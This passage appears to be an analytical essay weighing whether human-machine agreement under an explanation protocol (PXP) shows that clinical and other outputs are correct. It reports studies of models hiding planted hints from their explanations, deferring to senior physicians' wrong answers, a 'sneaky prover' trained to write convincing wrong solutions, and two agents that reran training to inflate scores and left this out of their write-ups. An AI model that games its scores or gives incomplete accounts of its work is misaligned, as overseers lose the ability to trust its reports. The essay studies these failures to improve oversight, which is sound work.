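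Agreement is strong evidence that an output is correct if the two sides reach it independently. Suppose a machine and a radiologist each choose from five possible diagnoses and get 80 of 100 films right. Suppose also that their mistakes are unrelated and spread evenly over the wrong diagnoses. They would both be right about 64 films and make the same mistake about one, so 64 of their 65 agreements would be right. If the radiologist copied the machine every time, they would agree about all 100 films, but only 80 of those agreements would be right.

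A PXP session usually falls somewhere between these extremes, because each side can see the other's answer and reason before it replies. The case for treating the final agreement as a check on the output then rests on four premises:

1. A person who reads the machine's explanation can spot a wrong output.
2. The explanation reflects how the machine reached the output.
3. An objection from one side leads the other to a better answer.
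4. The test of whether two explanations agree is reliable.

### Whether readers spot wrong outputs

An earlier experiment had shown that a theory learned by a machine can improve people's performance, and Ai and colleagues tested whether such a theory can also worsen it. They disguised noughts and crosses as a game about islands and resources, so that participants would be less likely to recognise it. Everyone saw the correct moves for some practice positions, and one group also saw a machine's explanations of those moves. The main comparison was between two groups of 29 people with middling initial scores.

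The explanations made no detectable difference in positions that a player could win in one move. They helped in positions that took two moves, where the rule was short: make two pairs and leave the opponent with none. (A pair is two of a player's marks in a line whose third place is empty.) In positions that took three moves, the scores of people who had seen the explanations fell. The full rule for these positions has seven parts, and none of the 86 written answers about them described the strategy well.

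The machine's strategy was correct, so this experiment doesn't test whether people notice a wrong one. But people who get worse after reading a correct explanation seem unlikely to find the fault in an incorrect one. The effect depended on the task, since three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent benefit or harm.

To find out what a reader's acceptance is worth, researchers have to include wrong outputs and measure how often people accept them. The calculation is:

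odds that an accepted output is right = odds before anyone read it × (share of right outputs accepted ÷ share of wrong outputs accepted)

A reader who accepts right and wrong outputs equally often adds no information, however carefully they read.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, measured both shares. They asked 240 people whether used cars were overpriced and gave them advice from GPT-5.1, which was right about 75 per cent of the cars. Some participants also saw an explanation. Some saw the model's separate verdicts from the photographs and from the specifications, as well as its overall verdict. The last column of the table follows from their figures:

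| What participants saw | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Accepted advice that was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 68% | 56% | 78% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 72% | 64% | 77% |
| Overall verdict, explained | 72% | 60% | 78% |
| All verdicts, explained | 77% | 65% | 78% |

Advice that a participant had accepted was only slightly more likely to be right than advice that nobody had read, and explanations hardly changed this. Explanations made people's decisions more accurate overall, but mainly because people accepted more advice and most of it was right. Accepting all the advice would have made 75 per cent of decisions correct, compared with 62 to 67 per cent for the four groups.

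The separate verdicts are the closest parallel to a PXP record, because they let people see whether two assessments agreed. The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right equally often whether or not the verdicts agreed. People still accepted more advice when they could see agreement, and seeing disagreement didn't change their decisions. A clinician who sees in a file that the machine and a colleague ratified each other might likewise accept their conclusion more readily.

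Physicians do better than these participants, who were not experts. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer questions about skin disease. The physicians then saw a language model's answer with its sources, and judged whether the sources supported it. Three physicians rated each of 192 answers. When most of the three found support in at least one source, the answer was right 92.9 per cent of the time, compared with 65.8 per cent otherwise. Their judgements therefore helped to identify correct answers, but the same figures imply that most raters found support for 11 of the 24 wrong ones.

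Physicians were also more likely to give up a correct answer when they thought a source supported the model's wrong one. In 48 cases, a physician was right at first and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they saw no support for the model's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought a source supported it. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign support at random, so the cases with apparent support may have been harder. Still, many of these physicians gave up a correct answer even though they had recorded it before seeing the model's, which is the usual precaution against copying.

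Experience only partly protects people from accepting a wrong output. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent. For very experienced readers, it fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. The drug-synthesis sessions of Mestha and colleagues may show a similar difference. The chemist with less chemical training accepted the model's first plan in 12 of 20 sessions, and the one with more accepted it in seven. With so few sessions, this could be chance, but it is consistent with the idea that agreement depends partly on how much the reader knows.

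The best evidence that explanations help comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), in which 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 cases each. Some worked alone, and the others received GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its list of five possible diagnoses, or its diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Those who received the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who received a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

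Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists catch the model's errors, but their figures for wrong diagnoses don't clearly support this. When the diagnosis and any explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the model 30.4 per cent of the time if it showed its reasoning and 30.6 per cent of the time if it gave only a diagnosis. The advantage of showing the reasoning therefore seems to come mostly from cases in which the model was right. The model was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step (80 per cent of cases, against 75).

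The list of five did much worse, with radiologists following its first suggestion 80 per cent of the time when both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong. Other formats have failed too. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026) found that physicians trusted about half of the false diagnoses, averaged over several kinds of explanation. Heat maps led to the most false diagnoses. In a randomised trial that *AI Consilium* (2026) cites, biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect.

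The protocol doesn't have to depend on readers alone, because either agent can consult an oracle. A hospital could check a sample rather than every film. It could pick 50 agreed films at random and compare the diagnoses with the later course of each patient's illness, which often shows whether the diagnosis was right. If all 50 were right, the error rate among agreed films would probably be below about 6 per cent. That assurance would come from the follow-up rather than from the agreement.

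### Whether the explanation reflects the reasoning

Rule-based systems meet this condition almost automatically if their explanation is the rule that produced the prediction. A language model generates its explanation as more text, and nothing guarantees that this text describes what produced the answer.

Researchers test whether a model's explanations are faithful by planting hints. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, ask it again with a hint that favours one option, and, if the answer changes, check whether the explanation mentions the hint. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models acknowledged the hints between 39.7 and 89.9 per cent of the time. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. An earlier study cited by Young found rates of 25 per cent for Claude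 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

The models acknowledged "sycophancy" hints, which encourage them to agree with someone else's opinion, only 53.9 per cent of the time. These hints matter most for PXP because every REFUTE from a person contains that person's preferred answer and so works like one. A machine might change its diagnosis because a radiologist objected, then explain the new diagnosis entirely in terms of the film. An observer would see a REVISE with a sensible medical reason and no sign of deference.

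The missing information is often in the model's working notes. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared the notes that reasoning models write before answering with the answers that users see, in 10,506 cases where a hint had changed the answer. The hint appeared in the notes but not the answer in 55.4 per cent of cases, and in both in 32.4 per cent. PXP messages contain only the finished explanation, so a designer who wanted to catch these omissions would also have to store the notes and have someone read them.

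Clinical explanations raise a similar problem. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) removed concepts that medical models had cited, to test whether those concepts had affected the answers. Only 19.2 per cent of the cited symptoms passed, compared with 31.8 per cent for anatomy, the best category. In one case, the model cited heart abnormalities, which had influenced its answer, alongside unusual physical features, which had not. The test may be a little harsh, because if a film shows two signs of pneumonia and either is enough for the diagnosis, removing one changes nothing, even if the model used both. But it would be easy to add to a session. If the machine's explanation for diagnosing pneumonia on film 7 is a white patch in the right lower lobe, the radiologist could mask that part of the film and ask again.

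Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a case in which an explanation misled mainly by omission. The research group they work with, Epoch AI, gave two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a training method that would match a recent human one. Neither came close. Both repeated almost identical training runs, which gives random variation more chances to make a useless method look good. In the transcripts, both models recognised that this would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 called its reruns an attempt "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5's final write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all.

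The write-ups also described in detail the new methods, which did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye note that the descriptions were not directly untrue, so a reviewer who checked each sentence might have found little to refute. The researchers discovered the problem by reading the transcripts and the results.

Defenders can reasonably reply that an explanation can be a good argument for an output even if the machine reached the output in another way. If the machine points to a white patch in the right lower lobe, the radiologist can check the film for it. Similarly, readers can check a mathematical proof without knowing how its author found it. This reply works when the explanation contains everything needed to establish the output. It fails for the training methods, because their apparent success depended on how many runs the models had tried, and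 the explanations left that number out, so readers couldn't take it into account.

### Whether an objection improves the answer

When a machine gives in to an objection, its answer improves only if the objection was right. Language models often seem to respond to who is objecting as well as to the content of the objection. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) showed models a physician's incorrect answer and varied the physician's seniority. Models were more likely to adopt the mistake when the physician had greater authority. For GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 5, this effect was largest when the mistake was attributed to a specialist in the field.

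*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) used a set-up closer to a PXP session. An imaging system stated its reading of a scan, then received false findings and had to revise or defend its position. In a planned test, the researchers rejected the hypothesis that the supposed source of the findings would make no difference. They describe the work as a pilot and acknowledge that they varied the source less cleanly than an earlier experiment with people had.

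Some deference is sensible, because specialists are right more often than other people. But it creates a problem for PXP, because a REVISE has the same form whether the machine found the patch when it checked again or deferred to the sender's rank. Designers could reduce the problem by hiding the sender's rank from the machine, but this wouldn't help if the machine treats any objection as a sign that it was wrong.

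The evidence about people's revisions is more encouraging. In the experiment by Chanda and colleagues, seeing the model's answer led physicians to correct 110 wrong answers and to change 23 right answers to wrong ones. This was partly because the model was usually right. With a less accurate model, physicians who were just as willing to revise would have corrected fewer answers and introduced more errors.

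The best reply on the machine's side is to let the model revise its prediction only if its accuracy improves on a validation set, which is a set of cases with known answers. Mestha and colleagues did this in their experiments with a database. Suppose a model correctly diagnoses 80 of 100 films with known diagnoses, and a radiologist then objects to its reading of film 7. The system adds the objection to the model's prompt and runs the 100 films again. If the score rises to 86, the model revises its answer. If the score falls to 78, the model keeps its answer and sends REFUTE, because the radiologist's authority alone is not enough to change it.

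This check has three weaknesses:

- **Chance:** A language model's answers are partly random, so the score may rise by a few films for no reason. A small gain on 100 films is weak evidence that the objection was right.
- **Facts about one case:** "You have mixed up left and right on film 7" may be true and still have no effect on the other 100 films. The model would then refuse a correct objection.
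- **Repetition:** If the model can try many revisions against the same films, one of them will eventually pass by luck. The models that Epoch AI tested raised their scores in much this way.

A larger set of films would reduce the effect of chance, and a second set that the model uses only once would avoid repetition. Facts about a single case must be checked differently, such as by looking at the film again. In the sessions with chemists, neither side had to show an improvement before revising.

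Defenders can also point out that a mistaken revision need not be permanent. Each agent stores the messages it receives, so a record of the session contains the machine's original answer, the objection and the revised answer. If a radiologist's objection led the machine to drop a correct diagnosis, a colleague can find that diagnosis in the record. Whenever an objection reversed a diagnosis, a hospital could show both versions to a second reader without saying which came first.

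### Whether the test for agreement is reliable

In the radiology experiment, the language model that compared explanations received a prompt similar to "Are these two reports/pathways consistent with each other?" Consistency is a lower standard than agreement. "White patch in right lower lobe" and "fluid around the left lung" are consistent because both can be true of the same X-ray, but they are different reasons for a diagnosis. If both sides had diagnosed pneumonia, a literal answer to the prompt would lead to a RATIFY despite the different reasons.

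Young's results suggest that the choice of judge can matter a great deal. Three automatic methods classified the same 10,276 cases by whether a model's reasoning acknowledged a hint, and their overall acknowledgement rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For sycophancy hints, agreement between two of the methods was as low as 0.06, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. These figures can't be assumed to hold for AGREE, because comparing two explanations is a different task from recognising an acknowledgement. But both tasks require a program to interpret prose, and looking for an acknowledgement of a hint that the researchers planted is arguably the easier of the two.

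Even a fairly accurate judge can cause trouble, because a session gives it several chances to make a mistake. Suppose both sides have the right diagnosis, but the machine's explanation stays wrong, and the judge mistakenly accepts a wrong explanation 10 per cent of the time. In a session with five replies from the human side, the probability of at least one false RATIFY is:

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

This assumes that mistakes are independent. If the judge always makes the same mistake about the same words, repetition adds less risk, but a bad explanation that passes once will pass every time.

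Using several independent judges reduces the risk of a false RATIFY. If three judges each accept a wrong explanation 10 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority accepts one only 2.8 per cent of the time. Over five replies, the risk falls from 41 to about 13 per cent. But three language models may well make the same mistakes, because developers train them on similar text. At least one judge should therefore be a person or a simple program that checks, for example, whether both explanations name the same lobe.

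Before relying on any judge, a research team could have radiologists label a few hundred pairs of explanations as agreeing or not, and count how often the judge gave the same label. The pairs should include hard cases that differ only in the word "no", the side of the body or a missing finding. The team should report the rates of wrong acceptance and wrong refusal separately, because wrongly accepting an explanation ends the discussion, while wrongly refusing one usually just prolongs it.

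### What the record is still worth

Suppose that all four premises fail in a hospital: its radiologists accept too many wrong outputs, the machine's explanations only partly reflect how it reached its outputs, the machine defers to rank, and the judge is lenient. The final agreement would then be little evidence that a diagnosis was correct, but the record of how the two sides reached it would still be useful. Someone investigating a missed tumour could see what the machine first proposed, who objected and why, and which side changed its position.

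Designers of business software also want such records, but for auditing. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) describes a protocol for recording work that people and AI agents share. In one example, an agent drafts a reply to a customer and proposes a refund above its own limit. A reviewer changes the wording and the amount, and gives goodwill as the reason. A second reviewer has to approve the new amount before another agent issues the money. Weeks later, an auditor has to reconstruct all of this. In many companies, the reviewer's change would survive only as the final text or as a remark in a chat.

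Under CHAP, the change becomes an entry that can include the exact edit, the reason for it, and a digital fingerprint of the content. The protocol adds entries to a log and never overwrites them. The version from June 2026 is a draft, with two working implementations. It differs from PXP in what it records and in what it leaves to people:

| | PXP | CHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Response to an output | RATIFY, REFUTE, REVISE or REJECT | Approve, reject, edit, abstain, escalate and others |
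| How the response arises | From a comparison of answers and reasons | A person or agent chooses it |
| Reasons | Both sides give one in every message | A reviewer can attach one to an edit |
| "I should not decide this" | No label | A separate entry, distinct from silence |
| Protection of the record | Not specified | Additions only, with optional signatures |

The protocols would work well together. PXP makes the machine state a reason that somebody can later check against the facts, while CHAP establishes who approved what and makes the history hard to alter. CHAP's option to abstain would also have suited the radiologist who was unsure about several of the Covid films. But a signed approval adds no evidence that an output is correct, because a reviewer can sign without checking it carefully.

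The record becomes evidence about correctness once someone adds the outcomes. A hospital could compare the labels from a year of sessions with what it later learned about the patients. It might find that 95 per cent of diagnoses were right when the radiologist had recorded the same one in advance, but only 75 per cent when the machine had revised after an objection, which would show which sessions need a second reader. It could also check whether the machine revises more often for senior staff, and whether those revisions were right.

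Checking whether agreed outputs are correct requires outcomes from a fair sample of cases. Hospitals usually follow up the patients they are worried about, so when the human and the machine agree that nothing is wrong, their conclusion may never be tested. Unless hospitals also follow up a random selection of these cases, errors that both missed will not be counted.

### Solutions that weaker readers can check

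Another approach is to train the machine to write solutions that are easier to check. Researchers at OpenAI published one version in 2024, which they called a prover-verifier game. It has three players, all of them language models:

- A small *verifier* learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
- A *helpful prover* earns rewards for correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
- A *sneaky prover* earns rewards for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.

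Over several rounds, the sneaky prover exposes the verifier's weaknesses, the verifier learns from them, and the helpful prover learns to write in a way that leaves less room for error. In tests on school-level mathematics problems, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions as training went on, although the training had used only the small model as a judge. They became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions.

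Training of this kind aims to make readers accept more correct solutions and fewer wrong ones. Those two rates determine how strongly a reader's acceptance indicates that a solution is correct, and PXP leaves both to the reader. However, the trainers need to know which solutions are correct, which is easy for school mathematics and expensive for X-rays. The sneaky prover also shows that a system can learn to write wrong answers that look easy to check. PXP is still useful here because a reader who isn't convinced can object and get a reply, which isn't possible with a written solution alone.

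### Proofs that nobody has to understand

A proof checker almost entirely removes the need for a human reader to judge whether a proof is correct. In a language such as Lean, an author writes a mathematical statement and its proof as code, and a small program tests whether each step follows from the rules of logic. If the program accepts every step, the statement is true, unless the checker itself has a fault. This holds regardless of who wrote the proof, whether its comments are honest, or whether any person could follow it. Georges Gonthier completed a proof of this kind for the four-colour theorem in 2005. Some mathematicians had been reluctant to accept the original 1976 proof because it relied on a computer to check far more cases than a person could by hand.

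Such a proof, like Thompson's chess table, can be correct and beyond human comprehension. The four premises don't apply to it, because nobody has to spot an error by reading, the program checks the explanation itself, an objection can't change the checker's result, and no judge has to compare two pieces of prose. PXP instead provides a reason that a person can discuss, but it doesn't guarantee that the output is right.

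The guarantee covers only the statement that the author wrote down. Suppose an engineer specifies a sorting program by requiring only that its output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a checker would accept a proof of this. The engineer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. For the program that grouped amino acids, a suitable statement might be that the output is as long as the input, that every letter in LIVFMWAY becomes A, and that the other groups follow similar rules. A checked proof of that statement would have ruled out the grouping error.

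A person still has to decide whether the formal statement expresses what they want, and a labelled exchange is well suited to that. The machine could propose a specification and explain it in ordinary language, and the engineer could refute it with an example such as the empty list. Once they agreed on the specification, the checker would check the output against it. This approach is possible for programs and mathematics, where the requirement can be stated exactly, but not for film 7, because the presence of a tumour cannot be logically deduced from the brightness of the film's pixels.
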